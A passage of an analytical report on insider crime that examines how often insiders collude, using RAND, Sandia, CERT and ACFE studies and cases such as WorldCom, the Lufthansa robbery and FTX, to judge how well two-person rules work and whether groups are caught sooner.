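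In a set of insider crimes that researchers chose for their likeness to a nuclear theft, 71 per cent involved more than one person and 32 per cent involved more than one insider. In CERT's 2019 count, about 30 per cent of insiders had an accomplice and 13 per cent worked with another insider. But the first group of researchers was looking for elaborate crimes, and the employees who teamed up only with colleagues already had access to what they wanted to steal.

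### Three collections of major crimes

Public records contain few nuclear thefts, so US researchers have studied other crimes. *Major Crimes as Analogs to Potential Threats to Nuclear Facilities and Programs* (Reinstedt and Westbury, 1980), a RAND Corporation study funded by the nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, covers 121 high-value robberies, burglaries and frauds, drawn mostly from newspaper and journal articles. An insider definitely or probably helped in 34 of the 64 crimes (53 per cent) for which the researchers could tell. In 8 of 39 insider crimes, robbers forced the insider to help, often by holding the family of a bank manager or other senior employee hostage.

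Among the 54 of these crimes for which the exact number of participants is known, groups committed 44 and individuals acting alone committed ten. The study doesn't show how many members of each group were insiders, and the share of crimes involving insiders did not rise steadily with the number of participants. Insiders took part in 22 of 38 crimes with up to three participants, 5 of 17 with four to seven, and 7 of 9 with eight or more.

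Police made arrests in 15 of 26 crimes that involved insiders, compared with 9 of 32 committed only by outsiders. Reinstedt and Westbury thought this might be because insiders are usually amateurs. Another possible explanation is that investigators often learn that an insider helped only after they arrest somebody. Some of the unsolved crimes attributed to outsiders may therefore have involved insiders whom nobody found, in which case the 53 per cent figure is too low.

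A second RAND study, *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), covered only insider crimes. It started with 97 incidents but dropped 22, mainly because they were unsolved or poorly documented, and another 13 because the victims would not cooperate. Most of the refusals came from armoured-car companies and banks, the kind of guarded targets this section is about. Of the remaining 62 crimes, insiders committed 18 alone, 12 only with other insiders and 32 with outsiders. Eight of those 32 also involved more than one insider, so insiders colluded with each other in 20 cases.

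Sandia later did its own study of much bigger thefts, *The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015), which examined 23 heists and attempted heists between 1972 and 2012, most of them worth more than $30 million. Of the cases where it was known whether an insider was involved, six in seven had one. The study counted 27 insiders, using a broad definition that included customers and tenants. Twelve were willing, eleven acted under threat, and four did not know they were helping.

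Lafleur and colleagues report that heists with several insiders were more common than heists with one. This is less worrying for anyone relying on a two-person rule than it sounds, because most of these heists involved no collusion among insiders. Only one of the 23 heists had more than one *willing* insider. This was the 1987 robbery of the Knightsbridge Safe Deposit Centre in London, and the two insiders were the centre's owner and a customer who rented a box there. In every other heist with several insiders, the thieves had threatened or deceived all of them, or all but one.

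| | Reinstedt and Westbury | Hoffman and colleagues | Lafleur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 121 | 62 | 23 |
| Share with an insider | 53% of 64 crimes | 100%, by design | About 86% where known |
| More than one willing insider | Not reported | 32% of crimes | 4% of crimes |
| Coerced insiders | 21% of insider crimes | None in the 12 insider-only groups | 41% of insiders |
| Unwitting insiders | Not reported | Not reported | 15% of insiders |

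The 4 per cent figure may be too low. Sandia National Laboratories' *Heist Insiders* (2016), a set of cards describing individual insiders, lists two willing insiders each for the 1978 Lufthansa robbery in New York and the 2005 tunnel theft from Brazil's central bank in Fortaleza. Counting these two heists as well would raise the share to 13 per cent. The cards also differ from the earlier study on how some people got involved. The study describes the security chief in an attempted theft from the Sumitomo Mitsui bank in London as an opportunist, but according to the cards, criminals recruited him after he bragged about his job in pubs. With only 23 heists, a few such judgements can change the percentages considerably.

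### Did the controls make thieves form groups?

The share of groups in the RAND studies may be high because guards and divided access forced thieves to find partners. Or the researchers may have picked crimes that were famous or impressive because a group had committed them.

There are good reasons to favor the second reading. RAND's collection began in 1976 with 45 "capers", which its researchers defined as crimes that called for a "task-force" assault on a well-protected target, so it was bound to contain groups. Reinstedt and Westbury kept those 45 cases and used similar criteria for the rest, and Hoffman and colleagues then took some of their cases from the combined collection. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence that groups are common.

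Lafleur and colleagues chose their heists largely from popular lists of the most notorious ones. They found insiders much more often than the 1980 study had, and suggested that heists might have become larger and more complex in the meantime. The difference could also come from how the two studies chose their cases. Lafleur and colleagues left another 11 partly documented heists out of the analysis.

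Hoffman and colleagues give enough detail for a rough test of the first reading. If controls forced insiders to recruit each other, the insiders in groups should be the ones who lacked access. But all 12 insider-only groups had routine access to what they stole or damaged. Insiders also had routine access in 24 of the 32 crimes committed with outsiders, but only about 12 of the 18 insiders who acted alone had it. The crime required a particular colleague in just two of the 12 insider-only groups, both at post offices. The researchers concluded that most of the others had formed for psychological support, with employees urging each other on.

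These groups did not face strong security either, and their thefts look much more like ordinary workplace pilfering than theft from a well-guarded vault. In 11 of the 12 cases, the employer relied largely on trust in supervisors instead of strict rules, and supervisors sometimes took part in the theft. Ten of the groups stole repeatedly over a long period. At one Federal Reserve facility, which according to the study had no security measures, employees took more than $60,000 in coins and notes over two years before a routine audit exposed them.

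Insiders who worked with outsiders faced strong security more often than lone insiders did, but the difference is too small to mean much in a sample of this size. Guards and alarms protected 23 of the first group's 32 targets (72 per cent), and Hoffman and colleagues judged security to be high at 11 of the 18 organisations that lone insiders victimised (61 per cent).

The way researchers chose their cases therefore seems to explain more of the high share of crimes committed by groups than the controls do. Hoffman and colleagues warned that their sample was selective and could describe only the crimes in it. None of the 62 crimes took place at an organisation with security equal to that of a US nuclear weapons site, so the sample also can't show what happens under controls that strict. Like the surveys and court files, it leaves out anyone the controls deterred.

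### Getting past a colleague without recruiting one

Several insiders in these studies got past their colleagues without colluding with them. An armoured-car guard working for Los Macheteros, a Puerto Rican separatist group, tied up two co-workers and left with $7 million. In Chicago, a guard persuaded the two employees on duty with him to leave the building, then let in six accomplices who helped him take $4.3 million. Reinstedt and Westbury describe a guard who offered to clean his fellow guards' guns and robbed the company once he had disarmed them.

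Senior employees could use their authority over staff to commit these crimes. A museum's chief of security sent his staff away so that he could take paintings, and a bank manager hid illegal transfers by using terminals and identification numbers that tellers lent him because he was the manager. The staff were either absent or unwitting participants, and Hoffman and colleagues class both men as lone insiders.

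Some sites did not enforce their own rules. A bank in Nevada had a policy that no employee could open the vault alone, but a supervisor returned at night with two accomplices and stole $2.7 million. Hoffman and colleagues found that a failure to share responsibility for valuables had helped the thieves in 8 of the 62 crimes, and that poor supervision was a factor in 21.

Guards are often the second person. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, reports that guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in one database. Hoffman and colleagues give the same figure for their own cases. The guide warns managers against assuming that more guards automatically mean more security, and against trusting employees merely because they are well liked.

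The 41 per cent is a share of crimes that involved an insider, not of all crimes. In the earlier RAND study, guards took part in 5 of the 14 insider crimes at guarded targets, or 36 per cent, but in only about one in ten of all 48 crimes at those targets. An additional guard is both an obstacle and a possible accomplice, and these figures don't show which effect is larger.

Theft of nuclear material may not require a partner either. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan’s Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, nearly all the stolen weapons-usable material that authorities are known to have seized appears to have come from plants that process it in bulk. Workers there regularly handle powders and liquids, which are much easier to remove in small amounts, so one employee may be able to steal material gradually without help. The pattern covers only recovered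 material, but it suggests that a nuclear site's outer fences and guards are less of an obstacle to an insider than close measurement of the stock.

These studies offer almost nothing on classified programmes. Hoffman and colleagues mention espionage only in a footnote, which names the Walker family and Christopher Boyce as Americans who spied mainly for money. Both cases involved partners. John Walker, a US Navy officer, brought in his brother, his son and a friend, while Boyce used a friend to deliver secrets. But these are among the most famous spy cases of the period, so they are little guide to how often spies work together.

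### Three crimes with more than one insider

In June 1979 a father and son, both Wells Fargo guards, robbed the armoured car they were guarding between Ohio and Kentucky. They overpowered the driver at gunpoint, tied him up and drove off with $374,000 in cash, cheques and food stamps. Hoffman and colleagues report that the father, who had recently become a captain, had got his son the job under a false name because the son had a criminal record in another state. The pair left a note complaining about their wages of $4 an hour. Police found them at a friend's house the next day with all the money.

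This case is one of the studies' clearest examples of insiders working together against a colleague whose presence was supposed to protect the money. Acting alone, the father would have had to deal with two other people in the vehicle. His promotion allowed him to hire an accomplice he already trusted.

The Lufthansa robbery is harder to classify because it involved both a willing insider and a coerced one. In December 1978 about seven masked men took $5.8 million in cash and jewellery from the airline's cargo terminal at Kennedy Airport. A cargo agent with gambling debts had suggested the theft to his bookmaker. A few days before the robbery, he made himself hard to find when a security crew needed his signature to collect the cash, so it stayed at the terminal. During the robbery, the gang forced the night manager to open the vault.

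A second Lufthansa employee also knew about the plan, but accounts of his role differ. According to Reinstedt and Westbury, he and the agent discussed a robbery, but the agent went ahead without him and later paid him $10,000 to keep quiet. Hoffman and colleagues describe him as a plotter who backed out. According to the Sandia cards, he helped assemble the gang for $65,000, with another $50,000 if he lost his job. Such disagreements are a reason to be cautious about precise counts of insiders in old cases.

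Investigators became suspicious of this man when they learned he was preparing to leave for South America. He then told the police what he knew, and they arrested the cargo agent ten weeks after the robbery. By then, most of the money was gone. According to Lafleur and colleagues, the crime boss who received most of the cash had the others killed to avoid arrest. By early 1980, five people connected with the robbery were dead and two were missing.

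In Fortaleza, more than a dozen men posing as employees of an artificial-grass company tunnelled into the central bank's vault in August 2005 and took the equivalent of about $82 million in 2012 money. The Sandia cards describe two inside sources. One was a contract guard who befriended bank staff and passed on what he learned from them. Kidnappers extorted money from him and then killed him. The other was a former guard, whom two men approached six months before the theft. His firm had lost its contract with the bank five years earlier, so he had knowledge but no authorised access. Police caught him after a sister-in-law, jealous of the money he had spent on another sister-in-law, reported him.

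Both Fortaleza guards sold information, and the thieves got in through a tunnel. Counting the guards as two colluding insiders is defensible, but neither supplied an approval that the other lacked, so the case is not evidence about two-person rules.

Lone offenders also tell other people about their crimes. In the second-largest theft in Reinstedt and Westbury's collection, a computer consultant telephoned a Californian bank's transfer room in 1978, pretended to be one of the bank's officers and moved $10.25 million to his own account. The bank did not notice the theft and learned of it from the FBI, because the consultant had mentioned his part in it to a lawyer, who reported him.

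People can also keep quiet out of fear. Airline baggage handlers in a cocaine-smuggling ring intimidated co-workers who had found out about it. There may have been many more of these silent bystanders than smugglers.

### Sabotage: two physical cases

Only 3 of the 62 crimes in Hoffman and colleagues' study were acts of sabotage or vandalism, although the researchers searched a list of 292 anti-nuclear actions as well as RAND's collection of major thefts. In one, an insider who had worked as a computer security director planted a computer virus. The other two were physical, and in one of them the insider had a partner. No outsiders took part in any of the three.

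In the case where the insider acted alone, an employee set fire to the workplace with little planning and without departing from his or her daily routine. An accomplice with the same access would not have helped, and might have refused to take part.

In the assisted case, two employees damaged fuel at a commercial nuclear power plant to draw attention to what they said were unsafe storage practices. Both had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme and had passed a thorough background check and a psychological test. They seem to have been friends already. Of the 12 victims of insider-only groups, the plant was the only one where security did not rest largely on trust. Even so, the two probably did not team up to get past a control, because each had routine access to the fuel.

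Two physical cases can't show how often saboteurs work together, but the motives are more informative. A third of the lone insiders in the study acted out of emotional disturbance, frustration at work or some private reason, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that coworkers may not trust such people enough to join them. The two men at the nuclear plant both believed they were exposing a danger. Unlike a personal grudge, a grievance that several employees see as a matter of principle gives each of them a reason to take part.

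## How the groups formed

The two men who damaged fuel at a nuclear plant seem to have been friends before they became saboteurs. Many other groups of colleagues also had a tie before anyone proposed a crime. Some thieves do act as the recruitment claim describes, guessing which colleagues might agree and taking the risk of asking. But in several of the best-documented cases, the request came from a father or a boss, so the second person was hardly free to treat it as an ordinary offer.

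For *The Ties that Bind*, Free and Murphy (2015) interviewed 37 people convicted of frauds that each had committed with at least one other person, ranging from false financial statements to credit card fraud. They identified three types of bond, based on who mainly benefited and what attached the members to one another. In an "individual-serving functional" bond, the members are useful to each other and want the proceeds for themselves. In an "organisation-serving functional" bond, the members also have a practical working relationship, but the fraud mainly benefits their employer, as when finance staff overstate a company's profits. In an "affective" bond, emotional attachment holds the group together.

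People joined for different reasons depending on the type of bond. Only the first type looks much like the bargain over shares assumed in the recruitment claim. An employee who thinks he is rescuing the company or helping his brother may join without expecting a share.

The study can't show how common each type is, because it covers only a few dozen people, all of whom had agreed to join a fraud and were later caught. CPA Ontario's *Group Fraud* seems to describe the same project, though it counts 38 stories of group fraud. It adds a comparison with people who had resisted pressure to commit fraud, and concludes that an organisation's culture was the main factor pushing people into it. Prisoners have an obvious reason to blame their old employer's culture, so this conclusion deserves some caution.

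### Outsiders who approach junior staff

Strangers who recruit insiders usually come from outside the organisation. In CERT's 2019 count, the Software Engineering Institute found that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 insiders, 14 per cent of the total. It also found 238 insiders who had worked with outsiders. If these include all 157, outsiders initiated about two-thirds of the partnerships. The true share could be lower, because defendants seeking lighter sentences have good reason to tell the court that the crime was someone else's idea.

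An outsider also risks less than a colleague does by asking an employee to join the scheme. If the employee refuses, the outsider has no job at the company to lose, and the employee may not know the outsider's real name.

King (2012), in *Spotlight On*, examined the 24 cases in CERT's database with ties to organised crime. Four involved existing criminal groups such as the mafia. The other 20 involved "criminal enterprises", which King, following the FBI, defined as groups of six or more people with some kind of hierarchy. Outsiders took part in 21 of the 24 cases, and in 14 they approached employees and offered to pay them. Most of the insiders had low-level jobs. One, a bank teller heavily in debt, sold customers' personal details to members of the mafia for several years.

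These cases are useful for seeing how an outsider's first contact can grow into a group. They can't be used to estimate how often rings form, because King selected most of them for being rings.

More recently, criminals have made the same kind of offer online. ACAMS Today's *The evolving threat from within* (2025), an article for specialists in financial crime, describes how hackers bribed customer-support agents to get into the internal systems of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, at a possible cost to the company of up to $400 million. The agents were accomplices, since they took money for access, but nothing in the article indicates that they knew about one another.

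A two-person rule offers less protection against a hacker who bribes two agents separately, because neither agent has to sound out a colleague. One of the people the hacker approaches may still report the offer.

ACAMS Today also covers a bribery case at NHS Scotland in which a court jailed four men in 2025. Only one was an insider. He took kickbacks for awarding contracts to particular firms, so he colluded with outsiders rather than colleagues.

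### Friends and colleagues

In one of King's cases, a car salesman befriended a customer who worked at a credit-reporting company and learned that the customer's job was to enter and change data in credit reports. He offered $150 for each report the employee improved, so that other customers with poor credit could buy cars. The employee then recruited colleagues until five insiders were taking part. Every week the salesman dropped off a list of names and the payments.

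The salesman had to persuade only one person, who knew which colleagues to ask and could presumably tell them that the scheme already worked and paid. The company had a process for verifying changes to credit reports, but two of the five had the authority to override it. King doesn't say whether the group recruited those two because of that authority.

The number of people dismissed after a fraud can be a poor guide to how many colluded in it. According to ACAMS Today, Kenya's Equity Bank sacked or laid off more than 1,200 employees in 2025 after an audit found that insiders had stolen $11.6 million in 90 days. Some of the staff implicated had colluded, but others had only failed to report what they saw. The thieves made more than 40 of the transfers with a senior payroll manager's stolen login details, so they did not need the manager's agreement.

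### Relatives

Cummings and colleagues describe a bank branch manager who sold customers' account details. His father had met a man in prison who later ran an identity-theft scheme, and he introduced the man to his son. The man offered the manager $1,000 for each account. The manager refused at first, but his father eventually persuaded him. Over three months, the manager handed over the details of 25 people whom the man had named, and accomplices used them to withdraw $228,000. When investigators traced the leak to the manager, he confessed and helped them set a trap for the buyer.

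The recruitment claim rests on the assumption that a colleague who refuses becomes a dangerous witness. In this case, the son who refused would have had to report his own father, and he seems to have told nobody. His refusal did the father so little harm that the father could ask him again.

Relatives can also help without having any access. King describes a woman in a city tax office who made out property-tax refunds to bogus companies and gave the cheques to her niece, who could not have approved a refund herself. The niece paid the cheques into the companies' accounts and divided the money among the members of the scheme, which took $48 million over almost 20 years. A thief who needs someone to handle the proceeds for that long has good reason to choose a relative.

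The father and son who robbed their own armoured car in 1979 were both insiders, which is less common in family cases than having only one.

### Instructions from a superior

A manager who needs a second person can tell a subordinate to do the work instead of finding someone willing. The fullest record of this comes from WorldCom, a US telecoms company whose finance staff made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) traced for the company's board who gave the instructions and how employees responded. They could not interview Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, or the two managers who passed on most of Sullivan's orders. Their account therefore depends on documents and on the employees who received the orders.

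Much the same thing happened each quarter. Results fell short of what the company had led Wall Street to expect, and after the quarter ended Sullivan called for changes to the accounts. The orders went to David Myers, the controller, then to Buford Yates, who ran the General Accounting department, and then to Yates's staff. According to a 2002 complaint by the SEC, the US markets regulator, Troy Normand, an accountant in the department, telephoned the director of property accounting in five successive quarters and told him to change his records, saying that senior management had ordered it.

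At first the staff reduced the company's accruals, which are sums set aside to pay expected bills. Reducing an accrual makes costs look lower and profits higher. Several managers who looked after these accounts refused to take part.

| Who refused | What superiors wanted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Timothy Schneberger, international costs, April 2000 | $370 million | General Accounting got the account number from a junior analyst and made the entry |
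| Schneberger again, mid-2000 | $374 million | General Accounting made the entry |
| David Schneeman, acting finance chief of a subsidiary, mid-2000 | $50 million | General Accounting made the entry at head-office level |
| Charles Wasserott, domestic costs, mid-2000 | $255 million | The company took the same sum from a different account |
| Steven Brabbs, international finance, mid-2000 | $33.6 million moved onto the UK company's official books | He kept it off those books, but the original entry stayed in the US accounts |
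| Dolores DiCicco, wireless finance, early 2001 | $150 million | General Accounting made the entry |
| Wasserott again, about the end of 2000 | $60–70 million | His superiors backed him, and head office stopped asking |

These people held out under pressure. Myers threatened to fly to Washington and make Schneeman's entry himself. Yates told Schneberger that one request came from "the Lord Emperor, God Himself, Scott". DiCicco turned down Sullivan in person and told her staff not to accept orders from anyone else to make the entry.

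Yet in four of the seven cases the entry went through as requested, because General Accounting could change other departments' accounts without their agreement. Its staff could enter hundreds of millions of dollars based only on an email or a spoken instruction. If the accounting system had required the consent of the manager responsible for each account, Schneberger, Schneeman and DiCicco would together have blocked about $944 million, unless Sullivan had replaced them with people who would consent. WorldCom therefore shows that a refusal achieves little when the person giving the orders can go to somebody else, but it is poor evidence that a second approver is useless.

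Those who complied did so for different reasons, and some saw nothing odd in the requests. Daniel Renfroe, a manager in General Accounting, entered one reduction of $239 million whose only recorded support was a Post-it note with the figure written on it. He told the investigators that requests for large, round sums were not unusual. Many staff accountants, including some with professional qualifications, saw their job as simply entering numbers.

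Other people had doubts but accepted an assurance they could not check. Ronald Lomenzo, who oversaw accounting for international costs, complained to Sullivan that he didn't understand the size of the adjustments. Sullivan answered that the company as a whole had set aside enough, regardless of what Lomenzo's own accounts showed. Each department could see only its own figures. Sullivan also had an excellent reputation, and some employees told themselves he must have found a legitimate way to do it.

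Staff also went along out of fear. WorldCom was among the largest and best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi, and they believed they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully. When one employee asked Yates about a discrepancy, Yates reportedly threatened to throw him out of the window if he showed the numbers to the auditors.

Betty Vinson, who worked for Yates, is the best-known example of someone who gave in. According to a profile published by CFO, she balked at the false entries and then caved. She and Normand pleaded guilty to conspiracy and securities fraud (CBS News, *2 More WorldCom Execs Plead Guilty*). She testified that her superiors told her to make the entries because Ebbers, who was sentenced to 25 years, did not want to disappoint Wall Street (Las Vegas Sun, *Ex WorldCom exec sentenced to five months in prison*).

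Even the people who passed on the orders seem to have known the orders were wrong. In July 2000 a manager in General Accounting suggested treating the cost of unused network capacity as an asset instead of an expense, which would have raised profits immediately. Myers and Yates rejected the idea because they could find no support for it in the accounting rules. Nine months later, with the accruals nearly exhausted, they helped Sullivan do much the same thing, and over five quarters the company wrongly recorded $3.5 billion of running costs as assets. Myers later told the new auditors that the practice had been wrong but was difficult to stop once it had started.

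This second method involved more people. The property accountants had to record assets that nobody had bought, and another group had to report spending that nobody had approved. By the middle of 2001 employees were sharing their worries, and by the end of the year some were balking at the entries and thinking about new jobs. Mark Abide, the director of property accounting, had been taking Normand's calls. He later settled a civil fraud action, according to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 19776* (2006).

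It is hard to say how many of these people colluded. Vinson and Normand admitted to a conspiracy, and Renfroe may have been an unwitting participant. Other employees fell somewhere in between, because they suspected that the entries were wrong but made them anyway and chose not to ask. A chief financial officer already had such people on staff, whereas an outside criminal would struggle to find so many.

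The bank managers in Cummings and colleagues' study needed even less cooperation, because most of the subordinates they used were unwitting. The researchers suspected that junior staff hesitate to report a superior who breaks a rule, especially when the rule seems to have little to do with crime. In King's organised-crime cases, by contrast, managers recruited their subordinates as knowing members of the ring. The difference probably comes from how the two studies chose their cases, since a manager whose staff are all unwitting would not be part of a group of six conspirators.

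One of King's examples is the clearest case in CERT's files of insiders getting around a two-person rule. An employer required two employees to issue each tax refund, but both employees belonged to the same ring.

At FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, the fraud needed only a few people because they controlled both the software and the money. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive, also owned most of the trading firm Alameda Research. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified at Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial that Bankman-Fried had told him and Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, to change the exchange's code so that Alameda could withdraw more than it had deposited. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she had used customers' money to repay its lenders on Bankman-Fried's instructions. Wang, Singh and Ellison pleaded guilty, and the jury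 convicted Bankman-Fried.

The three were Bankman-Fried's subordinates and also had personal ties to him. Wang had been his friend since their teens and had lived with him at university, Singh was a friend of his younger brother, and Ellison had been his girlfriend. Singh testified that two months before the collapse he learned how much customer money was missing, confronted Bankman-Fried, and then stayed on. A rule requiring three senior people to approve any change to customers' accounts would have done little good if these three had been the approvers.

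### Employees on their way out

An employee who plans to leave has less to fear from the employer and may be able to offer a colleague something better than a share of the proceeds, such as a job at the new firm. The two programmers who pooled their access before trying to join a competitor are one example.

CERT's researchers use the term "ambitious leader" for a person who recruits other insiders to steal information for some larger purpose, and "entitled independent" for one who acts mainly alone, to take material to a new job or their own business. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) applied these labels to 29 thefts of intellectual property from US organisations for the benefit of someone abroad. They attributed 19 to ambitious leaders and 10 to entitled independents. Most of the thieves were still employed when they stole but were about to resign or change jobs.

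Collins and colleagues seem to have applied the label more loosely than its definition suggests, so this may not mean that two-thirds of the thieves recruited colleagues. They gave it to the insiders in all 18 cases in which the foreign organisation had played a part in the theft or knew about it. One of these insiders was a senior engineer who sold trade secrets to a company in his country of birth for more than five years, and they mention no colleague in their summary of his case. They say only that "some" of the 29 cases involved more than one insider.

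Former employees can also recruit insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former engineer at the chipmaker TSMC, who had moved to a supplier of chipmaking equipment, with obtaining secrets about TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process from former colleagues. They also charged two of those colleagues. If the charges are right, he recruited real accomplices after he had left TSMC, and he knew whom to ask because he had worked there.

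In the best-known prosecution from an AI developer, by contrast, the insider copied the files himself. A US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI systems. According to prosecutors, another employee, whom they did not charge, scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so that he would appear to be at work. This helped to hide Ding's absence, but he did not need the help to reach the files.

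### Why the second person is seldom a stranger

Someone who proposes a crime to an honest colleague may end up in prison. Maulidi and Muftah Ali (2025), in *A discussion of co-offending behaviours, social bonds and implications for auditing practice*, argue that this risk affects how offenders choose partners. They interviewed civil servants in one Indonesian regional government about group fraud and concluded that people are less likely to go ahead when they are unsure whether a possible partner is honest. Offenders therefore tend to choose people like themselves, whose attitudes they already know. When several colleagues are already cheating, there is less uncertainty and the next person is easier to recruit, so fraud can become widespread in one office while a similar office stays mostly honest.

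A few interviews in one government can't establish a general rule, and the idea that offices settle into one state or the other is mostly theory. But the argument fits the cases above. The credit-bureau employee approached coworkers, and the former TSMC employee allegedly approached former colleagues. The clearest exceptions are outsiders such as the Coinbase hackers, who could approach strangers because they had little to lose if someone refused.

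This makes it risky to estimate the strength of a two-person rule from the honesty of the average employee. Suppose one employee in twenty would join a fraud. If a thief needed one partner, chosen at random, the chance that the partner would agree would be one in twenty. If he needed two, the chance that both would agree would be one in 400. But a thief who knows his colleagues will not ask at random, and if the two partners are close friends or answer to the same boss, the second is much more likely to agree once the first has.

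The known refusals are also less reassuring than the recruitment claim implies, though they may be unusual because most refusals go unrecorded. The branch manager who turned down his father's friend later joined the scheme. The WorldCom managers who refused mostly took their objections to colleagues or superiors. Brabbs also told the company's outside auditors in Britain about his accounting entry, which angered Myers and Yates but did not stop the fraud.

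## Were larger groups caught sooner?

If groups give themselves away, as the leak claim holds, investigators should catch them sooner than individuals. ACFE has compared how long group and solo frauds last in at least four editions of its survey, and has never found that groups were caught sooner.

The most detailed comparison, in ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), gives a median duration of 16 months for frauds with one perpetrator and 18 months for frauds with two or more. ACFE concluded that group frauds cost more but were not necessarily harder to detect. That is still a problem for the leak claim, which implies that group frauds should be much easier to detect. The survey can't establish whether larger groups are caught sooner, because it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and plots that ended when a colleague refused to take part.

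### Equal durations in later surveys

The 2016 result held in other years. ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2014) found no correlation between the number of perpetrators and the length of the fraud. In 2022 the median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more, and ACFE remarked that groups "tended to be caught just as quickly" as individuals. The medians in the 2026 edition are the same.

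The three identical medians are less precise than they look. In the 2026 survey, ACFE found that 33 per cent of frauds lasted six months or less and another 23 per cent lasted seven months to a year. If the frauds in the second range were spread evenly over those months, the overall median would be between ten and eleven months. It is 12, so many examiners probably rounded durations to a year. Rounding could hide a difference of a month or two between individuals and groups, but not a twofold difference.

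### How short group frauds ought to be

A simple model shows how large the difference should be if members leak independently. Suppose each member gives the fraud away at a constant rate λ per month. The chance that a one-person fraud is still secret after t months is e^(−λt), which falls to one half when t = ln 2 / λ. A median of 16 months therefore gives a λ of about 0.043, or roughly a 4 per cent chance of exposure each month.

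A fraud by n people stays secret only while all n keep quiet. If each person's chance of keeping quiet for time t is e^(−λt), and they act independently, the chance that all n do is e^(−nλt). If the median fraud by one person stays secret for 16 months, the median for n people should be 16/n months, which is 8 months for two people, about 5 for three and 4 for four.

About 37 per cent of the groups in the 2016 survey had two members and 29 per cent had five or more. For that mix of sizes, counting "five or more" as five, the model predicts a median of about 5 months, but the actual median was 18 months.

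This version of the model overstates the effect of group size because it attributes every discovery to a perpetrator's indiscretion, when an auditor can find a false invoice without anybody talking. A more moderate version assumes that only tips increase with group size. Tips exposed 37.1 per cent of the frauds by a single insider in 2016. If the thief's own indiscretion led to every one of those tips, and audits and other checks found frauds at the same rate regardless of group size, the predicted medians would be about 12 months for two people and 9 for three, still well short of 18 months.

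### How the frauds came to light

In 2016 ACFE also compared how victims first learned of frauds committed by individuals and by groups. The differences were small, although ACFE had expected clear ones because members of a group can vouch for one another's false records. The table leaves out the less common detection methods.

| How the fraud first came to light | One insider | Several insiders | Insiders with outsiders |
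|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 37.1% | 41.8% | 44.4% |
| Internal audit | 15.3% | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| Management review | 14.5% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| By accident | 7.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Account reconciliation | 7.0% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Notice from law enforcement | 1.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Confession | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

Tips accounted for a larger share of discoveries in group cases, but the durations suggest that this was mainly because other methods exposed groups less often. The larger share is therefore weak support for the leak claim. If frauds come to light at a constant rate, tips exposed about 1.6 per cent of the still undetected solo frauds each month and 1.7 per cent of the group frauds. All other methods, including audits, reviews and accidental discovery, together exposed 2.7 per cent of the solo frauds and 2.2 per cent of the group frauds, a rate about a fifth lower for groups.

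The result depends on the two-month gap in the medians, which may be partly chance. If groups also really lasted 16 months, tips about them would have been roughly 16 per cent more frequent than tips about individuals. Even that would be a small increase for groups averaging more than three members.

Most tips probably don't come from members of the group. In the 2026 survey, employees supplied 55 per cent of tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent, while 14 per cent were anonymous. Some of these people, particularly the anonymous ones, may have been accomplices, but an employee can report a strange payment without having taken part in the scheme. Tips are therefore a poor measure of disloyalty inside a group.

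Confessions are a more direct measure. They exposed only 1.3 per cent of frauds by one insider, about the same share of frauds by several insiders, and a smaller share of frauds with outside accomplices. These percentages represent only a handful of cases, but if each member of a group were as likely to confess as an insider acting alone, confessions should have been much more common among groups.

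### What could cancel out the leaks

Extra members might make leaks more likely without shortening the scheme if groups are also harder to catch for some other reason. The obvious explanation is that groups conceal their schemes better. For example, a clerk is less likely to be caught by an account reconciliation if an accomplice does it. The lower rate of discovery by audits and reviews fits this explanation.

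But concealment can't explain the whole result. If each member of a pair generated as many tips as a lone thief, and the pair hid so well from auditors that the fraud still lasted 18 months, tips would account for about 83 per cent of detected pairs. The actual share for groups was between 42 and 44 per cent. Either members leak much less than the simple model assumes, or groups also discourage other people from reporting them.

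Seniority is another possibility, because senior people get away with fraud for longer and take part in groups more often. In 2026 the median fraud by an ordinary employee lasted 8 months, compared with 14 for a manager and 23 for an owner or executive. Owners and executives accounted for about a quarter of group cases in the 2018 survey, against an eighth of solo cases. If duration depended on rank alone, that difference would make group frauds about 12 per cent longer. This could hide a modest effect of leaks, but not a halving of the duration.

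Length of service works in the same direction. In ACFE's 2022 survey, fraudsters who had worked for the victim for more than ten years took a median of 24 months to catch, compared with 10 months for those who had been there for five years or less. But the long-serving fraudsters were only slightly more likely to have accomplices (64 per cent against 56 per cent), so their longer frauds can't do much to lengthen the average group fraud.

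The type of fraud probably matters even less. In 2014, 57 per cent of group cases involved corruption, compared with 23 per cent of solo ones, but the median corruption case in 2026 lasted 12 months, the same as the median for all frauds. Groups also committed more financial statement fraud, which typically lasted 24 months, while individuals committed more expense fraud, which typically lasted 18.

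Members of a group have reason to keep quiet, because someone who reports an accomplice usually exposes himself as well, and the longer he has taken part, the more he has to lose. A lone thief has the same reason not to confess, so this doesn't make a group safer than an individual. But a guilty partner may add much less risk than an innocent bystander, who can go to the police without fear of prosecution.

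Thieves also choose their partners, and in some cases they chose relatives, friends or subordinates. The simple model treats members as strangers who each decide independently whether to talk. Two brothers who will each stay silent as long as the other does are closer to one potential leaker than to two. If most groups are like that, their size should have little effect on how long they last.

### People who knew and said nothing

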